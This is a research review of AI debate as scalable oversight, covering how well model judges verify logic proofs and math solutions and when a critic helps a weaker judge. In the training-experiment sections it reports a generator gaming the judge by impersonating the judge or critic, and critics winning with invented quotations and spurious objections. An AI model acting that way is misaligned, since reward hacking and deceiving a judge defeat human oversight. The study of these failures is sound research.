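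Zheng, Li and colleagues tested the same ability on questions from the logic datasets themselves. In *Beyond Correctness*, they collected answers by ten models to questions from PrOntoQA-OOD, ProofWriter and FOLIO. For 600 of these answers, they decided by hand whether each step was true, false or unknown given the premises. They then compared their labels with those of GPT-4o, of DeepSeek-R1, and of a system in which a language model translates the steps into logic and a theorem prover tests them. The average macro-F1 scores, which give each label equal weight, were:

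| Dataset | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Translation and prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA-OOD | 48% | 61% | 94% |
| ProofWriter | 49% | 42% | 91% |
| FOLIO | 45% | 38% | 84% |

Macro-F1 can make a few mistakes look like many, so the two models may be better than their low scores suggest. Suppose there are 100 steps, all true, and a model labels 99 of them "true" and one "unknown". Its score is 99.5 percent for "true" and zero for "unknown", which averages to just under 50 percent. Several of the scores behind the averages in the table are between 49 and 50 percent, so something like this may well have happened. The table is good evidence that the prover was more reliable than the models, but it doesn't reliably show how often the models were wrong.

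The models often labeled a correct step false or unknown when it left something implicit or combined several inferences. They also confused "false" with "unknown". The first kind of mistake could put an honest debater at a disadvantage. A debater with 150 words has to compress the proof, and a dishonest opponent can then claim that the compressed steps don't follow.

In a second experiment in the paper, Zheng, Li and colleagues planted flaws in 150 of 200 PrOntoQA-OOD proofs and left the other 50 unchanged. They inserted a negated premise into 50 proofs, which added a false step but left the rest of the proof intact. They removed key steps from another 50 and added irrelevant material, and they put both kinds of flaw in the last 50. The models had to judge each step and decide whether the reasoning as a whole supported the answer. The table gives the share of proofs that each model placed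 in the right group.

| Proof | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78% | 96% |
| False step added | 72% | 90% |
| Key steps removed | 84% | 92% |
| Both changes | 90% | 82% |

GPT-4o again tended to be too strict, calling 54 correct steps incorrect. DeepSeek-R1 was more often too lenient, accepting 13 of the 100 incomplete proofs as complete. Zheng, Li and colleagues attribute this to DeepSeek-R1 often checking whether the conclusion followed from the premises, when it should have checked whether it followed from the steps in the proof.

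A judge with DeepSeek-R1's habit could do well in a PrOntoQA debate by solving the question itself and choosing the side with the right conclusion, regardless of the arguments. But it would miss a gap in an argument for a true conclusion. A debate between a right and a wrong answer never tests for this, so an experimenter would also have to show the judge some faulty proofs of true statements.

### How agents respond to criticism: knights, knaves and spies

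A judge who can check an objection must also be willing to act on it. The best evidence on how models respond to criticism in a logic problem comes from *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, in which Wu, Li and Li had teams of models discuss puzzles. The models voted on the answer, and an outside model stepped in only when there was no majority. The results are therefore mainly about when participants change their minds. Unlike a participant, a judge starts without a public answer to defend and has no teammates to agree with.

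In each puzzle, the players make statements and the agents must work out each player's role. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and spies may do either. In one small example, the agents are told that exactly one of the three players is a spy. Violet says that the number of spies is odd. Uma says that Violet is lying. Xavier says that exactly one of Violet and himself is a knave.

The hint makes Violet's statement true, so she isn't a knave and Uma is lying. If Xavier were a knave, his statement would be true, because he would be a knave and Violet would not. Knaves can't tell the truth, so he isn't one. If he were a knight, his statement would be false, because neither he nor Violet would be a knave. So Xavier must be the spy, which makes Uma a knave and Violet a knight. Solving the puzzle takes temporary assumptions and proof by contradiction, which PrOntoQA's simple chains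 never need.

The researchers generated 1,800 puzzles, 300 for each size from four to nine players. A team normally had three agents. Each agent first proposed a full solution, and the team then debated one player at a time. After each round, every agent could revise its answers. The team then voted on each player's role. If there was no majority, a supervisor model such as GPT-5, which was given the whole discussion, decided. The researchers varied team size, the mix of models, whether agents saw each other's stated confidence, the order of discussion, the number of passes through the players, and puzzle size.

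Answers improved a great deal between the first proposals and the end:

| Players in the puzzle | Puzzles solved by the team, before → after | Solutions correct for individual agents, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17% → 69% | 35% → 77% |
| 6 | 6% → 47% | 27% → 56% |
| 8 | 3% → 36% | 23% → 45% |

The supervisor may explain part of the team's gain, but it can't explain why the individual agents' answers improved. Extra thinking might, because agents restated their solutions after every round. None of the six experiments gave agents the same number of attempts without letting them hear from anyone else.

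Larger puzzles were harder for every team. Teams of strong models beat teams of weak ones at every size, and mixing different strong models seemed to help slightly. Adding a second pass, changing the order or showing confidence did not significantly change accuracy. Teams with a fourth agent did better, but the researchers always added the strongest model available, so the gain may come from that model's ability rather than the team's size.

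Majorities were hard to overturn. When an agent started a round in a correct majority, it ended with the right answer more than 97 percent of the time. When it started in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself 34.4 percent of the time and GPT-5 mini 30 percent. For the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the figure was as low as 3.6 percent in one team. Although rare, these corrections had the strongest positive association with a team's final accuracy, especially on larger puzzles.

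Wu, Li and Li describe this as majority pressure, but difficulty could produce a similar pattern. When a player is hard, most agents are more likely to start out wrong, and an agent working alone might also fail to correct itself. A cleaner test would show an agent the same objection while varying how many teammates disagree with the agent.

They also had DeepSeek-R1 rate each agent's arguments from 1 to 4, to test whether agents followed good reasons. Agents that followed highly rated arguments reached the right answer more than 90 percent of the time, while most agents that didn't were right less than 55 percent of the time. Some of this difference comes from the rating method. DeepSeek-R1 saw the correct solution and was told to give low ratings to attacks on correct reasoning, so the arguments it rated highly were already likely to lead towards the right answer.

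Good arguments did not always help the listener. In eight-player puzzles, GPT-5 mini's teammates reached the right answer 80 percent of the time after it gave a highly rated argument. For GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker model, the figure was 93 percent. Wu, Li and Li suggest that weak models can't recognise the quality of a strong model's reasoning, which would fit the PrOntoQA debates in which the judge failed to use a correct objection. But the difference may be due more to the teammates than to the model giving the argument, because GPT-4.1 mini's team included Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the better reasoners in the study, while GPT-5 mini's included the much weaker Flash-Lite.

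## How proof length and familiar content change the judge's task

PrOntoQA's program lets an experimenter make a proof longer, or its subject more familiar, without changing the rule of inference. Either change could affect how much a debate helps the judge. A judge that can follow a short proof alone has little to gain from debaters, and a judge that already believes one answer may give their arguments little weight. Most of the evidence comes from models that solved problems alone, so it may not fully apply to judges.

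### What made proofs hard in 2022

Saparov and He tested GPT-3 and InstructGPT on proofs of one, three and five steps, with 400 questions for each combination of length, sentence order and setting. Only InstructGPT beat chance. With invented names, it did well on proofs of one and three steps, but its results at five steps depended on sentence order. When the paragraph listed the rules in the reverse order of the proof, only 54.5 percent of its five-step proofs passed the most permissive measure, valid proof accuracy, with a margin of error of about 5 points.

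InstructGPT did much better when the statements were true of the real world than when they used invented names. With true statements, its accuracy also did not drop as proofs grew from three steps to five, because it could use what it knew about animals to skip some steps. With false statements about real things, it did slightly worse than with invented names.

The experiments say less about distractors. Every question had one, and Saparov and He did not test what happens as the number grows.

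The step checker showed that only about 6 percent of InstructGPT's steps were invalid on the five-step questions with invented names. The failed proofs usually first went wrong at a misleading step rather than an invalid one, so accumulated invalid steps do not seem to explain most of the failures. This is true even though random errors at that rate would leave about 51 percent of 11-sentence proofs with no invalid steps, close to the 54.5 percent that passed.

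Saparov and He concluded that the model could take single steps but was bad at planning, often choosing the wrong step when several valid ones were available. Two remedies made no significant difference. Sampling 40 answers to each question and choosing the most probable proof gave 56 percent, and showing the model examples of searches that recovered from wrong turns gave 55 percent.

A judge given a finished proof only has to check each step, which was the part InstructGPT did well, and doesn't have to plan. A model's decline in writing longer proofs may therefore overstate how much harder those proofs are to judge.

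### How 2026 models cope with longer proofs

Searches found no accuracy by proof depth for a 2026 frontier model on PrOntoQA, ProofWriter or FOLIO. The closest results come from newly generated problems. Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026), in *Certify What You Plant*, wrote a program that produces English problems in a simple form of first-order logic and verifies that no proof can avoid any of the planned steps. Models had to say whether the premises proved a statement, disproved it or left it open. These are the scores on the problems that had a proof one way or the other:

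| Model | 1–3 steps | 4–7 steps | 8–12 steps | 13 or more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning effort | 90% | 45% | 22% | 13% |
| gpt-oss-120b, low reasoning effort | 89% | 40% | 13% | 10% |
| Number of problems | 29 | 73 | 139 | 166 |

The longest proofs had 20 steps. When gpt-oss-120b failed, it typically answered that a premise was missing, so the statement could be neither proved nor disproved. In every such error that Juran and colleagues traced by hand, the premise was in the text. Longer problems also had more premises, but that doesn't explain the whole decline in accuracy. Among problems with fewer than 15 premises, accuracy still fell from 58 percent for proofs of up to seven steps to 17 percent for proofs of 13 or more.

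In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) asked eight models whether a statement could be proved from a program in Prolog, a programming language in which each line states a fact or a rule. Guessing would score 50 percent. Accuracy fell with depth even for the strongest models. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate up to depth 16 but scored 67 percent at depth 20. Claude Opus 4.7 declined sharply between depths 14 and 16 and was near chance at depth 22. Most of the others approached chance beyond depth 10.

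The number of proof steps grows much faster with depth in the Prolog programs than in PrOntoQA, so their depths are not comparable. Each extra level in PrOntoQA adds one step, but a rule in the Prolog programs often has two or more conditions, and each condition needs its own proof. The median program had 133 tokens at depth 0, about 2,500 at depth 10 and 62,000 at depth 22, and the proof of the deepest statement needed every line of the program. A model that fails at depth 10 here might easily manage a ten-step PrOntoQA proof.

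Al-Negheimish and colleagues also separated the effect of depth from that of length by asking shallow and deep questions about the same programs. They compared the results with those from the original design, where deeper questions came with longer programs. The table shows the average for four open models.

| Depth | Program grows with depth | Program always about 2,600 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 85.5% |
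| 4 | 97.8% | 77.3% |
| 8 | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| 10 | 69.8% | 68.3% |

The right-hand column shows the effect of depth alone, a drop of 17 points. The top row shows the effect of irrelevant text. At depth 0 a model only has to find a stated fact, yet accuracy fell by almost 14 points when the fact was in a long program. The distracting lines lowered accuracy about as much as the extra depth did.

Several models increasingly answered "unprovable" as the programs became more complex, whether or not that was right. Even correct answers often had bad reasons. At depth 22, GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 statements but named the missing fact in its reasoning summary in only 34 cases. A judge that tends to answer "unprovable" would not favour either side in a debate between "true" and "false", but in a debate between "true" and "unknown" it would tend to pick "unknown" whatever the debaters wrote.

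### Are the three datasets still hard?

PrOntoQA and ProofWriter questions of up to five steps are probably easy for strong models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made no mistakes on proofs up to four times as long, and models newer than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 now exist. Elasky and colleagues looked for hard problems with checkable answers for their debates and found that most benchmarks were saturated or had unreliable labels. FOLIO's errors make scores near the top hard to interpret.

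Hsiao and Dutta found that models with more than about 1.6 billion parameters were much better than smaller ones at PrOntoQA-OOD's harder rules, such as proof by contradiction. But models above that size can still do poorly. Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, extended PrOntoQA to greater depths and tested Qwen3-1.7B on it. The model scored 57.1 percent after training on problems that gradually required it to look further ahead, and 52.0 percent after an equal amount of training without the gradual increase. After the gradual training, it also scored only 54.9 percent on ProofWriter with open-world labels and 45.8 percent on FOLIO, each of which has three possible labels.

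The released questions could still test a small judge, but a strong judge would need longer ones. Before relying on length, an experimenter should know whether a "five-step" question really takes five steps. Juran and colleagues found that ProofWriter's depth-5 questions contain an average of 4.74 steps that no proof can avoid, which is close to the stated depth. Depth-5 problems in FLD×2, another generated dataset, contain only about two such steps.

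One of their examples has the same shape as a PrOntoQA chain, though they did not audit PrOntoQA itself. It has a starting fact and five rules, each leading to the next. If modus ponens is the only rule of inference, every proof must contain the same five steps. If the reasoner may also merge two rules into one, there are 42 different proofs, and no single step appears in all of them. Every proof still takes five steps and uses every premise, but a judge might not check the same steps that appear in the gold proof.

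### A simple model of when debate helps

The numbers in this model are invented for illustration. A judge working alone has to check a proof of *k* steps and checks each one correctly with probability *q*. If every check is correct, the judge gives the right answer. If any check fails, it guesses. Its accuracy is

*q*^*k* + (1 − *q*^*k*)/2 = (1 + *q*^*k*)/2

With *q* = 0.95, this gives 0.89 at five steps and 0.80 at ten.

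In a debate, the honest debater points to the one false step in the opponent's proof, and the judge checks only that step. The opponent defends the step persuasively, so the judge is less likely to check it correctly, with probability *r* = 0.70. Accuracy is then (1 + 0.70)/2 = 0.85, regardless of the proof's length.

Debate does better than the judge alone when *q*^*k* is smaller than *r*, which happens when *k* is greater than log *r* / log *q*, or 6.95 here. Debate therefore does better only on proofs of seven or more steps. Its advantage is less than a tenth of a percentage point at seven steps and 17 points at 20.

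The crossing point depends heavily on the judge. If *q* were 0.85 and *r* stayed at 0.70, debate would do better on proofs of three or more steps. This value of *q* roughly reproduces gpt-oss-120b's results. A model that got each step right with probability 0.85 would complete about 73, 42, 20 and 7 percent of the proofs in Juran and colleagues' four groups, if all lengths within a group were equally common. At low reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120b scored 89, 40, 13 and 10 percent. The pattern is similar, but the model had to find those proofs and not just check them, and a judge this weak might also have a lower *r*.

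Several assumptions go into the calculation:

- **Errors are independent.** In practice a judge may find some whole questions easy and others hard. Suppose it checks every step perfectly on half the questions and has a *q* of 0.90 on the rest. The average is still 0.95, but accuracy at ten steps is 0.84 instead of 0.80, and debate doesn't win until nine steps.
- **A judge that makes a mistake guesses.** If it gives the wrong answer instead, accuracy falls to *q*^*k* alone and to *r* in a debate. The crossing point stays the same.
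- **The dispute comes down to one step.** This suits a PrOntoQA proof with a single planted error. It doesn't suit every kind of problem. Kenton and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on training with debate, report that verification sometimes required an independent derivation, which is much harder than checking one localized error.
- **The honest debater always finds the flaw.** This is the assumption on which debate's constant accuracy depends.

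There is some evidence that narrowing a dispute helps weak judges in particular. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a protocol in which two models cooperate to settle their disagreement step by step. For one pair of models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the cooperative protocol beat debate by 6.3 percent on average with the weakest judge, but did worse than debate by 3.7 and 2.8 percent with two stronger judges. The stronger judges could apparently learn more from the full argument than the weak judge could. The protocol has no opponent trying to defend a false step, so it doesn't directly test the model above.

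### When the honest debater misses the flaw

A debater has to find the false step before it can point to it, and in a long proof there are more places to look. Suppose that the honest debater must check all *k* steps and gets each one right with probability *c*. If it slips anywhere, it names no useful flaw and the judge guesses. The accuracy of debate becomes

(1 + *r* × *c*^*k*)/2

and now falls with length too. The table keeps *q* = 0.95 and *r* = 0.70.

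| Steps | Judge alone | Debate, flaw always found | Debate, *c* = 0.99 | Debate, *c* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88.7% | 85.0% | 83.3% | 77.1% |
| 7 | 84.9% | 85.0% | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| 10 | 79.9% | 85.0% | 81.7% | 71.0% |
| 20 | 67.9% | 85.0% | 78.6% | 62.5% |

Debate wins for proofs of at least nine steps when *c* = 0.99, and at least 18 steps when *c* = 0.97. If the debater is no better than the judge at checking steps, debate never wins at any length, because the judge faces a persuasive opponent without gaining any benefit. This fits the pattern Elasky and colleagues found with their critics.

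Debate does better if the judge checks the whole proof itself whenever the debater fails. It would then still win for proofs of seven steps or more, though by a smaller margin. But the judge would need to know that the debater had failed, and a mistaken objection looks much like a good one until somebody checks it.

In the 2024 PrOntoQA debates, a judge could probably reject the negated proofs after a line or two, regardless of *k*, so none of this describes those debates very well.

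### An experiment that varies the length

No published debate study appears to have varied proof depth. Kenton and colleagues (2024) did not break down their PrOntoQA results by number of steps, and Engels and colleagues varied model capability instead.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) provides the closest evidence on proof length, though it divided reading-comprehension questions by difficulty instead. The experimenters estimated difficulty from the answer that a debating model preferred to defend. With debate, judges were right on 82.5 percent of easy questions and 65.7 percent of hard ones, compared with 73.5 and 56.7 percent with consultancy, an advantage of 9 points in both groups. Against a stronger baseline, in which the judge hears a separate consultant for each answer, debate's advantage was 0.3 points on easy questions and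 3.7 on hard ones. The larger advantage on hard questions is what one would expect if replies matter more when questions are harder, but a question can be hard for reasons other than the length of the reasoning.

A direct test could use PrOntoQA questions with 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps. The generator normally makes chains of no more than ten concepts, so it would need a small change. The experimenter should ask short and long questions about the same paragraphs, as Al-Negheimish and colleagues did. Otherwise, longer chains would come with more text. "True" and "false" should be equally common at every depth. Each false proof should contain one planted error at a random position, so that the judge cannot learn where to look.

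The same judge would then answer every question under three conditions:

1. It sees only the premises and the question.
2. It also sees both proofs, without a debate.
3. It sees the proofs and the debate.

The difference between 1 and 2 measures the value of having a proof to read. The difference between 2 and 3 measures the value of the debaters' criticism, and the model's prediction is about this second difference. If the model is right, criticism should lower accuracy on short proofs and raise it on long ones.

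The experimenter can make that prediction more precise in advance. Showing the judge single steps, half of them false, gives an estimate of *q*. Showing the judge single steps with one argument for and one against each step gives an estimate of *r*. Testing the debaters on whole proofs shows how often they find the flaw. If the measured crossing point is far from log *r* / log *q*, at least one assumption is wrong, and the transcripts should help show which.

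gpt-oss-120b would be a sensible judge to try and DeepSeek-V4-Flash a sensible debater, because only the first had trouble with long proofs. With the illustrative numbers, the two protocols would differ by about 4 points at five steps and 5 points at ten. A test with 1,540 questions at each depth should detect differences of that size, though nothing could reliably detect the difference at seven.

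A 20-step proof in PrOntoQA's style would have about 160 words, slightly over the 150-word limit on speeches. Debaters could cite numbered lines instead of repeating them. Without something like this, the experiment would partly measure how well debaters can summarise.

### What the judge already believes

PrOntoQA's invented names stop a judge from answering from memory without following the argument. But unfamiliar wording can also make a problem harder. Juran and colleagues discuss Blocksworld, a planning task about stacking blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld, which changes only the names. They verified that the two have the same structure, yet the reported accuracy of models that preceded OpenAI's o1 fell from as high as 62.6 percent to below 5 percent with the changed names. On PrOntoQA, however, InstructGPT did about as well with invented names as with false statements about real things,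 so the unfamiliar words probably did not make the task much harder for it.

Comparing PrOntoQA's true, false and fictional settings would show how much a judge relies on what it already believes, and whether a debate changes this. Suppose, for illustration, that a judge is right 80 percent of the time when it reasons from the premises, but answers some share *b* of the questions about real things from memory instead. If memory always gives the right answer in the true setting and the wrong one in the false setting, the judge's accuracy is 0.8(1 − *b*) + *b* in the true setting and 0.8(1 − *b*) in the false one, a difference of *b*.

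Suppose that *b* is 20 percent when the judge works alone, and that a debate reduces it to 5 percent by drawing attention to the premises:

| Setting | Judge alone | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| True | 84% | 81% |
| Fictional | 80% | 80% |
| False | 64% | 76% |

An experimenter who used only true statements would conclude that the debate did slight harm. One who used only invented names would find no effect, and one who used only false statements would report a gain of 12 points. In this example, the debate made the judge reason from the premises more often but did not make it reason better. Real results would be messier, because a chain of false statements can end in a true conclusion. The experimenter should record whether each conclusion is true in the real world and analyse those cases separately.

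The judge's prior beliefs could also affect *r* in the model of proof length. In a false setting, the honest debater may have to persuade the judge to accept a step based on "All mammals are cats", while the dishonest debater can appeal to common sense. In the true setting, the honest debater can make that appeal. If judges resolve disputed steps much better in the true setting, their correct verdicts are partly due to what they already knew.

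Carro and colleagues studied prior belief in another way. They instructed model judges to adopt a particular view before the debate, correct for some judges and incorrect for others, and to revise it if given strong enough reasons. They could then measure how often debate corrected a mistaken judge and how often it misled one that started out right. They acknowledge that this is an imperfect way to create beliefs. A model may only be acting out the view it was given. PrOntoQA's false setting avoids the role-play because it conflicts with what the model learned in training.

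The prompt should tell the judge to treat every premise as true, even if it is false in reality. Without that instruction, a judge that rejects "All mammals are cats" may be refusing to accept the premise, or may have taken the question to be about real animals. Carro and colleagues note that their task was difficult because of its specialised content and did not require many steps of reasoning. With PrOntoQA, an experimenter could vary both the length of the proof and the judge's prior belief, and find out whether judges fall back on their prior beliefs when a proof becomes too long to follow.

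## What mathematics problems show about the same judges

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues also staged debates about school mathematics. The debaters, judges, rules and number of questions were the same as for PrOntoQA, and the judge could again read everything the debaters could. But the false solutions were mistakes a model had made on its own, rather than negated copies of correct ones like the false PrOntoQA proofs.

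### Thirty-two programs for each problem

The questions came from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems. For each problem, Kenton and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro write 32 short Python programs to compute the answer, then ran them. They used a program that produced the number in the answer key as the correct answer and one that produced a different number as the incorrect answer.

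Here is an invented problem. A baker makes 12 trays of 8 rolls, sells 72 rolls and packs the rest in bags of 4. How many bags does she fill? A model might write any of these calculations:

| Calculation | Result | Label | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12 × 8 − 72) / 4 | 6 | Correct | Sound |
| 12 × 8 / 4 | 24 | Incorrect | Forgets the rolls she sold |
| 12 × 8 − 72 | 24 | Incorrect | Forgets the bags |
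| 72 / 12 | 6 | Correct | Divides the rolls sold by the number of trays, for no reason |

The two incorrect calculations give the same number, so the number alone doesn't show what an honest debater should object to. The last calculation makes no sense but still gets the label "correct".

The method also works only if the model sometimes fails. If the model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that 32 attempts include at least one success and one failure is 1 − *p*^32 − (1 − *p*)^32. This is 97 percent when *p* is 0.90, 28 percent when it is 0.99, and 3 percent when it is 0.999. A strong current model would therefore give wrong answers to very few school problems, and many of those problems would probably be confusingly worded or have a mistake in the answer key.

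Gemini 1.0 Pro was also one of the four judges, so it had to recognise errors of a kind it makes itself. A judge that misreads a sentence when solving a problem may misread it again when judging. Supervisors could easily share blind spots like this with the systems they supervise, and a negated proof doesn't test for them.

### Logic and mathematics side by side

| | PrOntoQA debates | GSM8K debates |
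|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | The gold proof with its statements negated | A program that a model wrote in earnest |
| What can be marked | The conclusion and every step | The final number |
| Difficulty | The experimenter chooses the number of steps | Each problem has a fixed difficulty |
| Knowledge needed | None, if the names are invented | Arithmetic and everyday facts |
| Supply | Unlimited | About 8,500 problems, minus those without both a right and a wrong program |

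A judge can reject a negated proof when its first line contradicts a premise. A GSM8K program that fails to subtract the rolls sold has no such contradiction, so the judge has to compare it with the word problem. In this respect, GSM8K is the better test of whether a judge can follow reasoning. But a judge can also solve an easy problem itself and pick the program that matches its answer, without using the debate.

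Debate beat consultancy on both tasks. Kenton and colleagues show the GSM8K and PrOntoQA results only in charts, so a closer comparison is difficult. They analysed failed debates for PrOntoQA but not for GSM8K, so it is unclear whether the mathematics judges also disregarded correct objections.

*From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) shows how hard it is to control the difficulty of judging when the errors are ones models made naturally. Eight models judged pairs of solutions, without a debate, to problems from GSM8K and from MATH, a set of harder competition problems. When exactly one solution was right, the best judge scored 78 percent on GSM8K and 80 percent on MATH. Five of the eight did better on MATH. On harder problems, models may sometimes make mistakes that are easier to spot. With a generated proof, an experimenter can add steps while keeping the planted error the same.

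### When the critic knows more than the judge

In a May 2026 paper, Elasky and colleagues used natural errors in harder tasks, namely 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and the 120 grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The same strong model played both the proposer and the critic, and the weaker judge decided whether the proposer's solution was correct. In their form of consultancy, the proposer defended its own solution with no critic.

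In the post *When does debate help a weak judge?* (updated June 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added more than 700 hard mathematics problems. The table gives the judges' macro-F1 scores in percent. The "solution only" column gives the scores when the judge reads the solution without any further argument.

| Task | Strong model / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
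| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 73.9 |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 90.6 |
| Grid puzzles | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 77.3 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 |
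| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 |

Elasky and colleagues hypothesize that debate helps only if the critic is better than the unaided judge and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the two programming pairings that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge. The gpt-oss judge also checked less once there was a critic. Among its correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, it had worked through the solution in 82 percent of consultancy cases and 31 percent of debate cases.

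When they also replaced the 35B Qwen judge with the 122B model, debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the consultancy score rose from 69.2 to 80.5 while the debate score barely changed. This fits the hypothesis. A simpler prompt for the original judge also cut the lead, to 7.3 points, so part of the critic's original advantage came from the wording of the instructions.

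In mathematics, debate beat consultancy for all three pairings, but only the larger Qwen judge did better with debate than with the solution alone. In the other two pairings, the judge did worse with consultancy than with the solution alone, and debate recovered some or nearly all of that loss. Elasky and colleagues found in the transcripts that consultancy often led judges to agree with wrong solutions.

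A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 could favour debate just because judges agree with the proposer less often in debates. Elasky and colleagues replied that, on programming problems with the larger Qwen pairing, random verdicts with the same rates of agreement would score 49.8 percent for debate and 48.7 percent for consultancy, a gap of 1.1 points compared with the 14 they observed. The choice of measure still affects how large the benefit looks. For the same pairing in mathematics, debate scored 15.5 points higher than consultancy on macro-F1 but only 2.5 points higher on plain accuracy.

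It is also unclear how much the judges checked. In the paper, the judges who benefited usually worked through the solution themselves. But in the later post, Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges were mostly "rubber stamping" the critic. On the programming problems, the larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. The critic probably errs on harder cases, which would explain some of the drop.

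A generated proof could help settle this. The experimenter would write two objections in the same style, one to the planted error and one to a valid line, and show the judge one at a time. A judge that checks the proof should accept only the objection to the planted error.

### Right answers with bad reasons

The May paper deliberately left out mathematics. In pilot debates, Elasky and colleagues had found that the correctness of the final answer did not always match the quality of the reasoning. In one problem, about giving candy to 25 students, the proposer's answer of 300 differed from the official answer, but the critic called the derivation "logically sound". In another, about a sequence of numbers, the proposer got the right answer but never justified a claim on which the whole solution depended, and the critic accepted the claim. The critic failed to check the argument in both cases,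 but comparing the proposer's answer with the official one reveals the failure only in the first.

Wrong labels are another problem. Elasky and colleagues reviewed BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, and found problems with the instructions or tests in 57 percent of them. A critic can truthfully predict that a good program will fail a faulty test, so a debate may draw the judge's attention to the flaw in the dataset. Two sets of logic puzzles, Knights and Knaves and ZebraLogic, were too easy for the team's models, which solved them about as well as the labels allowed. Generated proofs can avoid both problems if the program that generates them has no bugs and can make them long enough.

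### Training a model to win mathematics debates

In their August 2026 paper, Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to win debates about mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. The model solved problems as the generator and argued against the solutions as the critic. It improved in both roles during training, but the judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed the same.

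The judge voted eight times on whether each final answer was right. If six votes favoured the generator, the generator's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The experimenters used the answer key only to measure progress. They compared debate with training the generator on the judge's votes without a critic, and with training it directly on the answer key. The highest accuracy on problems held out from training was:

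| Training | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed about 45 percent of the gap between the judge's votes and the answer key. It mattered more later in training. Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The generator learned to add text impersonating the judge or the critic, and by 60 percent of the way through training it did this in almost every solution. With a critic, it did not learn to do this, and its accuracy stayed near its peak.

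Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. A critique helped this judge, and letting the generator reply to the critique helped further. With the reply, the generator became nearly as accurate as it did with the normal judge and one critique. The extra round had not helped the normal judge. This difference may explain why more rounds made no difference in the earlier studies, where many judges could work out much of the answer themselves.

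The extra round did not make the arguments honest, however. With the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the question. The generator answered with capital letters and accusations. The final answers still became more accurate, but checking them against the answer key doesn't reveal how many of the objections were true.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that they scored only final answers, and that a model can reach the right one by flawed reasoning. In the bakery problem, a critic could correctly object that 72 / 12 makes no sense. A judge that accepted the objection and voted against the answer would be marked wrong, because 6 is correct. To vote correctly, the judge has to solve the problem independently.

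Making the generator write in numbered steps did not help. Kenton and colleagues tried this without a critic, with a length limit on each step, and accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. They suspect the format took effort away from the mathematics. But the judge still decided only whether the final answer was right, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if each step were rewarded separately.

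The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words. They also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues on MATH, in which the generator improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The model in that experiment could already solve most of the problems, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues restricted its reasoning to 768 tokens. With generated proofs, an experimenter could instead add steps until the task was hard enough.

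### Choosing between proofs and mathematics

The right material depends on the question about the judge:

| Question | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Did the critic name a real flaw, and did the judge accept the objection for the right reason? | Step labels |
| Which of the four causes explains a wrong verdict? | Step labels |
| At what length does a judge begin to benefit from debate? | Controlled depth |
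| Do extra rounds help because the task is too hard for the judge? | Controlled depth |
| Can a judge catch the mistakes that models really make, including ones it would make itself? | Natural errors |
| What tricks does a model learn when it trains against the judge? | Free-form solutions, with final answers to measure accuracy |

Controlling proof depth would be especially useful for the question about extra rounds. Switching off a judge's reasoning makes it worse at solving problems, but probably also worse at understanding the debate. Giving the same judge a 20-step proof instead of a five-step one would make the problem harder without changing the judge. If rebuttals helped only with the longer proofs, this would support the explanation suggested by the weakened judge's results.

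Experiments could combine natural errors with step labels by applying the GSM8K method to generated logic. A model would attempt each proof 32 times, and the step checker would find the first invalid line in each failed attempt. The failed attempts would have to contain flawed proofs, however. On long proofs, gpt-oss-120b's usual mistake is to answer that a premise is missing, which gives a dishonest debater no flawed proof to defend.

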